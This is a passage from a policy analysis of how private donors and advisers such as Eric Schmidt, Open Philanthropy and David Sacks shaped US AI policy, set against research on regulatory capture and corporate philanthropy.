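FACA does not cover SCSP because no agency set it up or manages it (see "Was the commission open to the public? The lawsuit over its meetings and records"). The court confirmed in June 2020 that the commission's meetings had to be open, and the commission closed 16 months later, so the public had only a short time to use the rights it then lost.

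Losing the ethics forms made little difference to what the public could see, because the government never released Schmidt's. But an ethics official could have read his form and told him to stay out of a discussion, and nobody in government has that job at SCSP. Tax law restricts financial dealings between a foundation and the people who run it, but it does not require Schmidt to step aside when SCSP gives advice that might help a company he owns shares in.

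Bajraktari also joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, which advises the President and is managed by the Department of Commerce. Because FACA applies to that committee, the public can see some of the advice he gives there, but not the SCSP meetings where he may have developed it.

### What SCSP cannot do

SCSP has no mandate from Congress, and no agency has to reply to its recommendations, whereas the Pentagon had to reply to the commission's. Unlike a temporary government organisation, it cannot borrow federal staff free of charge, and it has no official right to the classified briefings that the commission received. Its recommendations also lack the standing of a text agreed by 15 people appointed by both parties.

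Tax law also gives SCSP less freedom to campaign for a particular bill than the commission's staff had. Writing legislation for Congress was a normal part of the commission's work, but a private foundation generally owes a penalty tax on money it spends trying to influence legislation. The Schmidts' foundation reported no such spending on its 2021 return. Two years later, Bajraktari asked the Senate to appropriate $32 billion for AI research. He may well have stayed within the law, because foundations can publish non-partisan research that takes a position and can give a legislative committee technical advice if it asks in writing. Schmidt can also lobby with his own money.

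### How the Cyberspace Solarium Commission continued

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission also became a private project after it closed in December 2021. Its successor, CSC 2.0, is part of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Mark Montgomery, the commission's former executive director, leads the project, and the original commissioners are still involved. The members of the 9/11 Commission likewise set up a non-profit in 2004 to press for their recommendations. A commission's leaders often want to see their advice carried out, so Schmidt's colleagues staying together after 2021 is not suspicious in itself.

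SCSP differs from CSC 2.0 mainly in who controls it. CSC 2.0 joined an existing think tank with its own management and donors, whereas the AI commission's staff went to work for their former chairman's foundation. CSC 2.0 also started with a small staff and a narrower job. It publishes a yearly assessment of what has happened to the cyber commission's recommendations, along with new studies on subjects such as ports and aviation. SCSP took on a new programme covering most of national strategy.

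The cyber commission compares less favourably on openness. Congress had exempted it from FOIA and FACA, so the public lost no access under those laws when it went private. CSC 2.0 is no more open to outsiders than SCSP is, so critics who object to private successors on that ground should object to both.

### Names for a commission on defence budgeting

Schmidt Futures paid for a project at the Federation of American Scientists that included lists of candidates to serve on or staff a federal commission on Pentagon budgeting. In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress created a commission on this subject, the Commission on Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution Reform.

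The subject mattered to Schmidt, who had invested in companies that wanted the Pentagon's business. Start-ups often struggle to sell to the Pentagon because it plans its spending years ahead. Schmidt's commission had called for faster budgeting, and one of its members, Gilman Louie, chaired the federation's board.

Interest groups often suggest names to lawmakers. Judging whether these lists had any effect would require comparing them with the people appointed, but the Tech Transparency Project does not identify anyone on them. A FOIA request could produce a copy if the federation sent one to the Pentagon, but not if it sent the names only to members of Congress. The size of the grant is also unknown. The Schmidts' foundation itemised its 2021 grants and listed none to the federation, so the money probably came directly from Schmidt Futures.

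The same return includes $417,000 paid to the Miller Center Foundation in Virginia for a "private national Covid-19 commission", which shows that a donor can sometimes fund a national inquiry without Congress creating one.

### America's Frontier Fund

Louie went on to lead America's Frontier Fund (AFF), a non-profit that invests in technology the government considers important. It is modelled on In-Q-Tel, the CIA-backed fund that his fellow commissioner Christopher Darby ran. The Schmidts' foundation gave $3 million for AFF in 2021 through the New Venture Fund, a charity that hosts other organisations' projects. Michèle Flournoy, the former defence official who praised the commission's report, became a director of AFF and an adviser to SCSP. LittleSis lists Jordan Blashek under both AFF and Schmidt Futures.

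America's Frontier Fund hoped to work with the departments of Commerce, Defense and Energy. The Day One Project had separately urged those three departments to set up a "Foundational Tech Fund" that would invest public money through a non-profit, and wanted Congress to provide $5 billion a year for ten years. America's Frontier Fund would have been an obvious candidate to manage some of that money.

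The Tech Transparency Project warns that Schmidt and his allies could use the fund to direct public money to companies he has invested in. This would be a more direct conflict than most at the commission, because an investment fund picks individual companies, whereas the commission mostly recommended broad programmes. But the group is warning of a risk, and does not show that Congress provided the $50 billion or that the fund put public money into any of Schmidt's companies. A useful test would be whether the fund's managers must disclose such overlaps and recuse themselves when one comes up, which any agency that gives the fund money could require.

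### A privatised commission or preserved expertise?

Winters calls SCSP "a privatized version of the AI Commission". This is mostly accurate, since SCSP has the same leaders, many of the same staff and much of the same agenda as the commission. Public money helped build the team's knowledge and contacts, and Schmidt's foundation now controls how the team uses them.

The Tech Transparency Project goes further and argues that Schmidt's organisations create an "illusion of consensus". A lawmaker who hears similar proposals from SCSP, Schmidt Futures, the Day One Project and America's Frontier Fund might count four independent supporters, even though Schmidt helped fund all four. This is a real danger with the Day One Project, where Schmidt's role was less obvious, but a smaller one with SCSP, which names him as chair on its website.

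If staff in the commission's last months already expected Schmidt to hire them, they had a reason not to disagree with him. The foundation's tax return does not settle whether they expected this. The foundation reported that it had not agreed to pay any government official, but a foundation must give that answer even if it has offered a job to an official who is due to leave within 90 days. Any offers made in that 90-day window probably came too late to affect the final report, which was complete by March 2021.

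In SCSP's defence, the people who understand a commission's work usually scatter when it closes, just as agencies start to act on it. The AI commission's staff had spent more than two years learning how the Pentagon buys technology and which lawmakers would sponsor a proposal. Congress often takes years to act, and later administrations can reverse what it does, so someone has to keep track of the recommendations. Continuity helped Bajraktari put the $32 billion target back in front of senators in 2023.

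This is a sound argument for keeping the team together, but not for having it work for its former chairman. A university or an existing think tank could have employed the same people with money from several donors. Schmidt's money, however, was available within days, so SCSP did not have to spend its first year raising funds. SCSP could keep that money and still voluntarily adopt some of the commission's old duties, for example by publishing the minutes of its panels and a list of its chairman's investments in the technologies it advises on.

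## The same routes under other donors and another administration

Private money other than Schmidt's has also reached federal AI policy. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, paid for fellows and research because it wanted to reduce the risk of a catastrophe caused by AI. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, advised President Trump on AI while he and his firm held stakes in hundreds of technology companies. Their aims differed from Schmidt's and from each other's, but they used some of the same routes.

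### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that, according to the article, Open Philanthropy "effectively created" in 2022.

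Horizon's arrangement is much the same as that of the Day One fellowships, except that Horizon also placed fellows in Congress. Section 208, the conflict-of-interest law, does not apply there, and a fellow in a Senate office follows the Senate's own ethics rules instead. FOIA does not apply either, so the public cannot demand the fellow's emails.

Horizon trains people with technical knowledge and helps them find posts for one or two years, mostly in AI and biotechnology. The case for this, as given in Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, is that policymakers struggled to keep up with social media and the gig economy and may do no better with AI. Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a favourable assessment written for donors, reports that every fellow who had finished the programme stayed in policy or public service. That is good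 for a government short of technologists, but it also means that whoever selects the fellows can affect policy long after the grant ends. Schmidt had this kind of influence in mind when he called the commission's former staff "emissaries".

The critics quoted by Politico feared that the fellows' focus on long-term risks would distract Congress from rules restricting technology companies now. Bordelon added that this distraction might benefit leading AI companies with ties to the network. Open Philanthropy had backed OpenAI early, and Moskovitz owned a stake in Anthropic.

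A later *Washington Examiner* article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, objected that some fellows had worked on subjects that matter to effective altruists, such as limits on selling advanced chips to China. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time, and many of its members worry about AI. But chip controls are a poor test of whether the fellowships changed anything, because Schmidt's commission had also wanted allied controls on chip-making equipment because of competition with China, and so did many officials with no connection to either donor.

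Moskovitz has since addressed part of the financial objection. In 2025 he moved his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity to avoid the appearance of a conflict, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving that November. Moskovitz no longer profits personally if Anthropic prospers, but the charity still has more to give away. Schmidt, by contrast, kept making private investments in AI throughout his time as commission chairman.

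### RAND and President Biden's AI order

Open Philanthropy also gave money to RAND, the research organisation. Jason Matheny, who had served on Schmidt's commission and then in the Biden White House, was by then its chief executive. Five gifts add up to $27 million:

- $5.5 million in April 2023, for a technology policy training programme and a research fund (Open Philanthropy)
- $10.5 million in October 2023 (Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives*)
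- $2.5 million in 2024, for more training and research (Open Philanthropy)
- $6 million for RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, some time after July 2024 (Open Philanthropy)
- $2.5 million in May 2025, partly for a new centre on China (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives (2025)*)

Open Philanthropy let Matheny decide how to spend all five. This gave RAND more freedom than a contract for a particular study would have, though the donor had chosen to back someone whose work on technology and security it already admired.

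In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that required developers of the most powerful models to report to the government on their training and safety tests. Politico reported that RAND had played a key part in drafting it. In the article, one AI researcher objected that RAND had been the first to propose important parts of the order, rather than just helping officials with their own plans, and called this an "influence operation".

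A September letter to Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024) alleged that RAND had an "outsized role" in the order, especially in the section with the reporting rules. It argued that the order would discourage innovation and protect established AI companies. The critics in Politico's first article worried instead that Open Philanthropy's network would lead to too little regulation of technology companies. The two groups disagreed about which way the money pushed policy, but they made the same objection to the method as Schmidt's critics did.

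According to the Senate letter, RAND's spokesperson said that it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. RAND thereby conceded most of what the AI researcher said, since whoever suggests the first version of a rule often determines what is argued about later. Fox News quoted a spokesperson as saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order, but his staff could still have had a large one. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) reports a more general defence, that RAND exists to research important subjects and share what it finds.

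Even so, officials routinely ask think tanks for ideas, and the White House was free to reject RAND's. The better complaint is that outsiders cannot compare RAND's suggestions with the final text. Schmidt's commission published much of the legislation it drafted, but FACA did not require the White House to publish what RAND sent, and FOIA does not cover the President's closest advisers.

Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI while on an IPA assignment, told the Washington Examiner that he "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Congress passed the IPA to bring technical academics into government, though the law was meant mainly to help state and local governments. He also said, correctly, that Presidents Biden and Trump had both used it to hire AI experts.

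The order itself did not last. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks became Trump's special adviser for AI and cryptocurrency that month. He was a special government employee and remained a general partner at Craft Ventures, the venture capital firm he co-founded. Press reports from December 2024 said the White House had scaled back the job because he did not want to sell his interest in the firm or work for the government full-time.

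The White House dealt with Sacks's conflicts of interest through waivers. Senator Warren described the first, from March 2025, in a letter to the Office of Government Ethics published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). Sacks and his firm had sold more than $200 million in cryptocurrency assets, at least $85 million of it his own. He kept some hard-to-sell interests in digital-asset companies, which made up less than 3.8 per cent of his investments. The White House accepted that his work could change their value, but judged them too small a share of his wealth to affect his integrity.

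A percentage is an odd way to measure a very rich man's temptation, since 3.8 per cent of each $1 billion that Sacks had invested would be $38 million. Warren asked for the total he had invested and for his financial disclosure form, which the government had not released. Without them, outsiders could not check the calculation.

A second waiver covered AI. Axios (2025) reported in June, citing a White House memo, that Sacks was selling holdings in companies such as xAI and Meta. Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025) reports that he and Craft Ventures still had more than 400 investments in technology firms linked to AI that December. Kathleen Clark, who studies government ethics at Washington University in St. Louis, called the documents "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance.

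Sacks answered that he had sold hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of investments at a cost to himself, and that the Office of Government Ethics had approved his waivers. The sales count substantially in his favour, and went further than anything Schmidt is known to have done. His claim about approval is weaker, because according to the March waiver, the White House consulted the ethics office but made the decision itself. Warren could not tell whether the office had supported that decision.

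The Block's *White House AI and crypto czar David Sacks rejects fresh conflict* reports that David Sacks's lawyers also told the New York Times, which had investigated his holdings, that he had filed the required disclosures and received an ethics letter for each subject. According to TheWrap, they also argued that Congress designed the special government employee category to bring in private-sector experts. Congress did, but it kept those employees subject to the conflict-of-interest law unless someone could justify an exception, so the quality of the justification matters.

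The most important AI policy that Sacks helped to shape was an executive order of December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for it for months. The White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it, so his influence evidently had limits. With so many companies asking for the same thing, it is hard to say how much his advice added. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist and an opponent of the order, said he worried more about Sacks's judgement than about his conflicts of interest.

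### The 130-day limit

In September 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren, Representative Melanie Stansbury and six other lawmakers wrote to Sacks to ask whether he had exceeded the limit for special government employees, who may work 130 days in any 365 (Elizabeth Warren's Senate office, 2025). If he had worked every weekday since the inauguration, he would have reached the limit on 25 July. The limit matters because special government employees are exempt from the ban on outside pay, while a regular official in his position would have had to stop taking money from Craft Ventures.

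According to the letter, the White House held that Sacks counted only the days he worked as AI and crypto adviser. The White House did not respond to Nextgov's request for comment for *Democrats launch ethics investigation into AI and crypto czar David Sacks* (2025). His spokesperson said he tracked his days carefully and split his time between Washington and Silicon Valley, according to The Shib Daily's *US Crypto Czar David Sacks Denies Exceeding Job Limit Amid Warren Probe*.

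That answer could well be true. Sacks had said before he started that he would spend half his time in Washington, and half of a year's 260 weekdays is 130, which leaves no room for extra days. The ethics office counts any day on which a special government employee does more than trivial work, so an afternoon of official calls from California counts as a full day. The letter asked about this and requested a list of dates.

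Sacks stepped down on 26 March 2026, saying he had reached the end of his time as a special government employee, Reuters reported. An administration official told The Daily Signal that Sacks had not served the 130 days consecutively. There seems to be no public list of the days he served.

Warren and Stansbury's bill on special government employees would have required the ethics office to agree to his waivers, required him to stay out of more matters that affected his investments, and made his disclosure form public, according to Elizabeth Warren's Senate office's *Warren, Stansbury, Members of Congress Launch Investigation* (2025).

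### The order that Trump called off

Sacks kept his access to the President after he left the job. In May 2026 Trump was due to sign an order on AI and cybersecurity. Most of it would have directed agencies to strengthen their defences. It would also have set up a voluntary process for developers to show the government their most powerful models before release, for up to 90 days, according to The Jakarta Post (2026).

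The White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some company executives were already flying to Washington. Sacks had phoned Trump that morning, "unbeknownst to anybody", according to an official quoted in *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks was worried that a voluntary review could become a compulsory licence. Frazier and Rozenshtein point out that the draft expressly ruled this out, but they accept that voluntary schemes can become templates for mandatory ones.

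This is more direct evidence of influence than anything on record about Schmidt and the White House, because the call and the decision came within hours of each other and officials connected the two. There is still some doubt about how much Sacks did alone. Semafor reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had also pressed the White House to drop the order, though Musk denied this. Trump told reporters that he himself disliked parts of the order. The White House released a version of it on 2 June, less than two weeks later, so the documented effect is a delay and perhaps some changes to the text.

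The technology companies were not united either. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary review, according to Fortune (2026). No disclosure law covers a private telephone call of this kind. FACA would have opened a committee meeting on the subject to the public, but it does not apply to one person calling the President.

Another White House adviser, Sriram Krishnan, soon followed a path closer to that of Schmidt's staff. Constantin (2026) reported in *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* that Krishnan, who had helped shape the administration's AI action plan, planned to leave at the end of June 2026 and start an outside institution for AI policy.

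### A science council of technology executives

Sacks now co-chairs the President's science council with Michael Kratsios. In September 2026, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* still described him as a top Trump adviser on AI.

At least eight of the 13 members named in March 2026 lead, founded or finance large technology businesses, or did until recently. They are Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, Sergey Brin of Google, Michael Dell of Dell, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Lisa Su of AMD, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, and Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle. The only current academic is John Martinis, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies quantum computing. Mervis (2026), in *Trump’s New Science Panel Is Stuffed With High-Tech Billionaires*, notes that two-thirds of President Biden's council belonged to the National Academies, the country's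 main honorary bodies for scientists, engineers and doctors.

Schmidt's commission looks fairly mixed compared with the science council. Lawmakers of both parties chose most of the commission's members, and a third of the full commission, including Schmidt, came from the big technology companies. One President appointed all of the council's members. FACA's balance requirement applies to the council as it did to the commission, and the President can still appoint up to 11 more members.

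As on the commission, the executives bring useful knowledge and many are rivals, but Nvidia, AMD and Dell would all benefit from advice to buy more computing equipment.

### Industry and the 2026 task force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced an AI task force, which he calls the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (Associated Press, 2026) lists members from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The task force reports to Trump and his chief of staff. It adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

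All the members named so far are government officials. This keeps executives off the panel, which should please critics of Schmidt's commission. Trump said that the task force would consult AI companies, along with consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. Those critics should be less pleased that it can hear from companies in private, because FACA does not cover a committee made up entirely of regular federal employees.

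The companies have a larger role outside the task force. Days before the announcement, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceXAI had agreed to a voluntary safety accord that encourages them to meet regularly and set standards. Three of the six have a leader or founder on the science council. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, expected the companies to form a self-regulatory organisation, an industry body that writes and applies rules for its own members.

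Clayton knows that model from his time as chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission, when he oversaw the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which has thousands of member firms and an independent board that includes public-interest directors. Nguyen warned that nobody would trust six AI companies to define safety and then judge themselves by their own definition. He wanted other members too, such as hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories and public-interest groups, and he wanted them to be able to appeal to a government official if the companies ignored them.

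If the companies set up such a body themselves, FACA would probably not apply to it unless the government managed it. The task force has other tools, though. *The national intelligence chief steering AI* (Gold, 2026) emphasizes using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly.

### The cases compared

| Case | Who paid | Who was paid | What was disclosed | Which law applied | What policy followed |
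|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt's commission | Congress | The commission and its staff | Many records after a lawsuit; Schmidt's ethics form withheld | Section 208, FOIA, FACA | Dozens of provisions in defence acts |
| Science office fellowships | Schmidt Futures, through other bodies | Two staff members, one later acting chief of staff | Little; press reports revealed most of it | IPA rules, sections 208 and 209 | No clear effect on AI policy |
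| SCSP | The Schmidts' foundation | SCSP's staff | Foundation tax returns | Tax law | Helped put the $32 billion target before senators |
| Horizon | Open Philanthropy, as first funder | Fellows in Congress, agencies and think tanks | A public list of fellows | Section 208 in agencies; each chamber's rules in Congress | Some worked on chip controls; effect unknown |
| RAND | Open Philanthropy, among others | RAND | The donor published its gifts | Tax law; FACA did not cover its advice | Reporting rules in the 2023 order, revoked in 2025 |
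| Sacks | Craft Ventures | Sacks | Waivers published; disclosure form withheld | Section 208 with waivers; the 130-day limit | The 2025 order against state AI laws |
| Science council | The Energy Department covers costs | Nobody; members are unpaid | Members' names | FACA; section 208 for members who are special government employees | Too early to tell |
| 2026 task force | The government | Federal officials | Members' names | Ordinary federal ethics law; FACA does not apply | Too early to tell |

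Schmidt used an unusual number of these routes. He chaired the public body, invested in the industry it advised on, helped pay for staff in the White House and then employed the commission's team. Open Philanthropy funded fellows and research, but its donors did not chair a federal commission. Sacks combined public office with private investments, but he is not known to have paid other officials' salaries.

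Much of the secrecy around Schmidt was ordinary. The government withheld Sacks's disclosure form as well as Schmidt's, and under both Biden and Trump, senators and journalists had to ask who was paying whom. What the public learned often depended on the donor. Open Philanthropy chose to publish its gifts to RAND, while Schmidt Futures never disclosed how much it gave to the Day One Project. Sacks's waivers, whatever their quality, record why the White House let him work on matters that affected his investments. There is no public evidence that anyone made such a decision about Schmidt.

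## Does private funding distort AI policy? The argument premise by premise

The people who object to Schmidt's money, to Open Philanthropy's and to Sacks's investments want different AI policies, but they make much the same argument. It has five premises:

1. Donors and advisers have a stake in the policy.
2. Their money, or a seat on an official body, gives them access to the people who make it.
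3. That access changes the advice the government receives.
4. The advice changes policy.
5. The resulting policy serves the public worse than disinterested advice would have done.

Private money has distorted policy only if all five premises are true. Journalists and watchdog groups have mostly documented stakes and access, because tax filings and emails can reveal both. They have found much less evidence about whether the advice changed, and even less about whether the public was worse off as a result.

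### Distortion, corruption, capture and persuasion

Distortion is a difference in advice or policy that results from who paid for it and favours the payer's interests or beliefs over the public's. It can happen without anyone acting dishonestly. For example, a foundation might fund only researchers who already share its outlook, and officials who hear mainly from those researchers would then get a slanted picture.

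Corruption requires a dishonest exchange, such as an official taking money in return for a contract. There is no public evidence of such an exchange in Schmidt's case.

Capture is closer to distortion. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, define regulatory capture as a policy outcome that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. This excludes bad laws that companies did not influence and good laws that they lobbied for. Capture need not involve corruption (*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Distortion covers more donors, since a philanthropist with no business interest in AI can also tilt policy towards a personal belief.

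In ordinary persuasion, people with a stake in a policy give officials evidence or arguments, and the officials know who is speaking and can compare it with what others tell them. Schmidt's *Wall Street Journal* article supporting chip subsidies was persuasion of this kind, at least for readers who knew about his investments. Wei and colleagues consider some industry participation inevitable and desirable, because regulators need industry's technical knowledge.

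### Do donors and advisers have a stake?

Schmidt had a large financial stake in AI throughout his time at the commission. In 2022 Winters also listed Schmidt's 20 per cent share in the hedge fund D. E. Shaw and his investments in Abacus.AI and Sandbox AQ, an AI and quantum technology spin-off from Alphabet. Schmidt may have made some of these investments after the commission closed.

A donor's stake does not explain why they give money away. The best evidence on motives comes from the charitable foundations of large American companies. For each pair of company and legislator, *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2020) counts how many of the issues the company lobbied on fell to that legislator's committees. The count changes when legislators switch committees. If a company gives more to charities in a district just after the local representative joins a committee that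 matters to the company, fondness for the area is an unlikely explanation, because the area has not changed.

The researchers found this pattern. Giving to a district also fell when its legislator left Congress, but it later recovered. The companies' political action committees (PACs), which give money to election campaigns, behaved the same way.

To estimate how much corporate charity is political, the researchers assumed that all PAC money is political. A 1 per cent rise in the number of shared issues was associated with a 0.637 per cent rise in PAC money and a 0.040 per cent rise in charitable giving. The ratio of the second increase to the first suggests that about 6.3 per cent of the charitable giving was political. Companies gave $18 billion to charity in 2014, so the political share would have been roughly $1.13 billion, or about 35 per cent of that year's spending on federal lobbying.

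This calculation depends on the strong assumption that a useful committee seat raises the value of a PAC dollar and a charitable dollar in the same proportion. If it raises the value of PAC money twice as much, the political share of charity doubles to 12.6 per cent.

A billion dollars a year is a lot of political spending for voters not to know about. But the study's main estimate is that almost 94 per cent of corporate giving had no political motive, so critics cannot assume that a donor with a stake is giving to protect it. The study also relies on the grants that corporate foundations report to the tax authorities. Schmidt Futures did not have to report its grants, so outsiders could not run the same test on it.

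### Does money or a seat bring access?

Companies do seem to use charity to get closer to politicians. In the same study, non-profits with a politician on their board were more than four times as likely as those without one to receive a corporate foundation's grant, after the researchers controlled for size, field and state. The researchers could not measure what the companies received in return.

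Schmidt joined the President's council eight years before he founded Schmidt Futures, so he had access to officials long before he became a major funder of policy work. Officials wanted to hear from someone who had run Google. Wei and colleagues list "status" among their 15 mechanisms of industry influence, meaning that officials may be more willing to adopt a view when it comes from someone they look up to. Limiting donations would not reduce influence that comes from status.

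Money mattered more at the White House science office, where Schmidt's funding helped put a fellow on the staff. But the fellow was a former Biden adviser who might have joined the office without that funding.

### Does access change the advice?

The most useful study on this question, *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues, 2021), looks at what non-profits tell the government after a company gives them money. Before a federal agency makes a rule, it normally has to publish a draft and consider comments from the public. The study matches comments from 2003 to 2016 to corporate foundations' grants, and covers 892 large companies and 11,002 non-profits that had received at least one such grant.

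A company and a non-profit were 76 per cent more likely to comment on the same rule if the company's foundation had given to the non-profit in the preceding year. Their comments were also more alike than those of other companies and non-profits writing about that rule, and most alike in the year after a donation. The researchers compared each pair with its own usual behaviour, so a long-standing relationship cannot explain the change. They also checked that similarly worded comments did not express opposite opinions.

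The researchers offer two explanations. Non-profits may alter their comments to please a donor, or companies may fund non-profits that already agree with them so that those groups can speak up. The researchers doubt that companies could always time their donations so precisely, but they do not rule it out.

Some of their case studies seem to fit the less innocent explanation. After a $1 million gift from Coca-Cola's foundation, an association of children's dentists stopped describing soft drinks as "a significant factor" in tooth decay and called the scientific evidence "unclear". In Florida, the state conference of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, received money from an electricity company and filed comments taken word for word from the company's lobbying material. Regulators later cited those comments when they cut the state's energy-efficiency goals by 90 per cent.

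These findings are harder to apply to AI policy. The companies in the study gave to charities of all kinds, many of which had no particular knowledge of the rule in question. Non-profits that specialised in research or policy seemed less likely to comment because of a donation, although that result was marginally significant at best. The Federation of American Scientists and RAND are both non-profits of this kind.

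A similar test of the Day One fellowships would compare how an office's proposals changed after a fellow arrived with how proposals changed at offices that had no fellow. Grassley asked for some of the records this would require. At the science office, the best-known AI policy of the period did not follow Schmidt's priorities, which counts against any large effect.

Critics would need to show that the commission's members would have given different advice without their investments and jobs. Congress had told the members to find ways to advance AI, and those from universities and research institutes signed the same report as the executives. These facts are reason to doubt that the executives imposed the general direction on everyone else, but they may still have influenced particular recommendations, especially those on buying commercial technology.

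### Does the advice change policy?

*Hall of Mirrors* also tested whether the comments influenced agencies. When an agency issues a final rule, it publishes a discussion of the comments it received. That discussion resembled a company's own comment more closely if one of the company's recent grantees had also commented on the rule. The effect was modest, at 16 per cent of a standard deviation. Agencies also cited the company by name 33 per cent more often, but this result comes only from agencies that regularly name commenters. Across all agencies, the effect was much smaller and, in some versions of the analysis, not statistically significant.

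Resemblance and citation show that the company had the agency's attention, but not that the agency changed the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study by Love of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love thinks agencies often mention a comment to protect themselves in court, particularly when they reject requests from well-resourced groups.

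Tran and colleagues also provide some of the best evidence against one theory of regulatory capture, which holds that companies overwhelm regulators with technical material that nobody else can match. They analysed 2,664 comments on 40 federal AI proposals and requests for information. Businesses supplied less evidence than others did in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited more research and more law.

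That is a point in favour of public comment procedures, but it has little bearing on Schmidt. The commission's staff drafted legislation rather than submitting comments, and lawmakers put some of it into defence acts word for word. For those provisions, the link from advice to policy is much firmer than any found in the studies of agency rules, although most of them made modest changes to the Pentagon.

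Influence over which issues officials discuss is harder to trace. Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on AI policy. Of these, 15 named agenda-setting as a way the industry exerts influence, 13 named direct advocacy, and 10 named influence over academic research. These are informed opinions about what companies do, and the interviewers did not set out to measure the effects. The commission may have helped set the agenda when it presented AI as a contest with China.

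*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) tried to map such influence through news coverage. It lists 27 mechanisms and reports 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The researchers state that they did not try to quantify how much capture occurs, and their counts would be a poor basis for such an estimate because they depended heavily on how the articles were chosen. Lobbying appeared in 40 per cent of the 25 articles that came from the researchers' own discussions, but in 3 per cent of the 75 they found through a systematic search of Reuters coverage.

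People also disagree about what counts. Two members of the team read each article separately, and at first they identified exactly the same mechanisms in only 21 of the 100 articles. In 35 they had none in common. They settled the differences by discussion. These were trained researchers with a shared list of definitions, so two newspaper readers looking at Schmidt's career may well agree no more often.

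### Is the public worse off?

This premise is the hardest to prove because it requires a view of what good policy would have been. Wei and colleagues decline to say which outcomes would amount to capture of AI policy, because people disagree about what regulation is for. They also note that critics complain both that the rules will be too weak and that they will be so strict that new companies cannot enter the market.

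*Hall of Mirrors* gives one general reason to expect harm. Officials often rely on rival groups to check one another, and they may give a non-profit's opinion extra weight because they think it is independent of companies. If they do not know that a company gave the non-profit money, they can misread its comment even when it believes what it wrote. The paper quotes a Monsanto executive on the need for "keeping Monsanto in the background" when supporting outside defenders of its weedkiller Roundup.

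Meredith Whittaker made the most specific case that the commission's advice would hurt the public. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group at New York University that studies the social effects of AI. On 1 October 2021, the day the commission closed, she and three colleagues signed a comment in which AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021) urged the government to reconsider the National AI Research Resource, the shared computing service that the commission had championed.

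They argued that only a few companies owned computing on the scale required, so the government would have to rent it from them. A programme meant to spread access to AI would then send public money to the firms that already dominated it and make those firms harder to regulate. They called the commission "a very conflicted body" and thought it unsurprising that a panel with executives from Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle would favour the idea. Whittaker told FedScoop that the service would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech" unless the government transformed it (*Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*).

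*The Steep Cost of Capture* (Whittaker, 2021) applies the same reasoning to science. Modern AI depends on data and computing power that a few companies control, so those companies can influence what university researchers study and what the public learns about AI. Whittaker compares this with the American military's influence over research during the Cold War. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, the article describes the commission as "populated by tech executives". That is an exaggeration, since Schmidt and executives from the big technology companies made up a third of it.

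Whittaker's criticism is still more specific than Warren's complaint about the $32 billion. Whittaker identifies one recommendation, names the companies that would benefit and explains how the public would lose. Three of the companies she names, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, had executives on the commission, and the commission said it wanted to use private technology instead of a new government data centre.

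Daniel Ho of Stanford University and three co-authors replied to such sceptics in *Do we really want Facebook and Amazon to rule AI?*, published in The Hill. They argued that AI research was already concentrated in private companies and that university researchers would fall further behind without a public service. They wanted the government to buy time on commercial systems at first while it built public ones for the long term.

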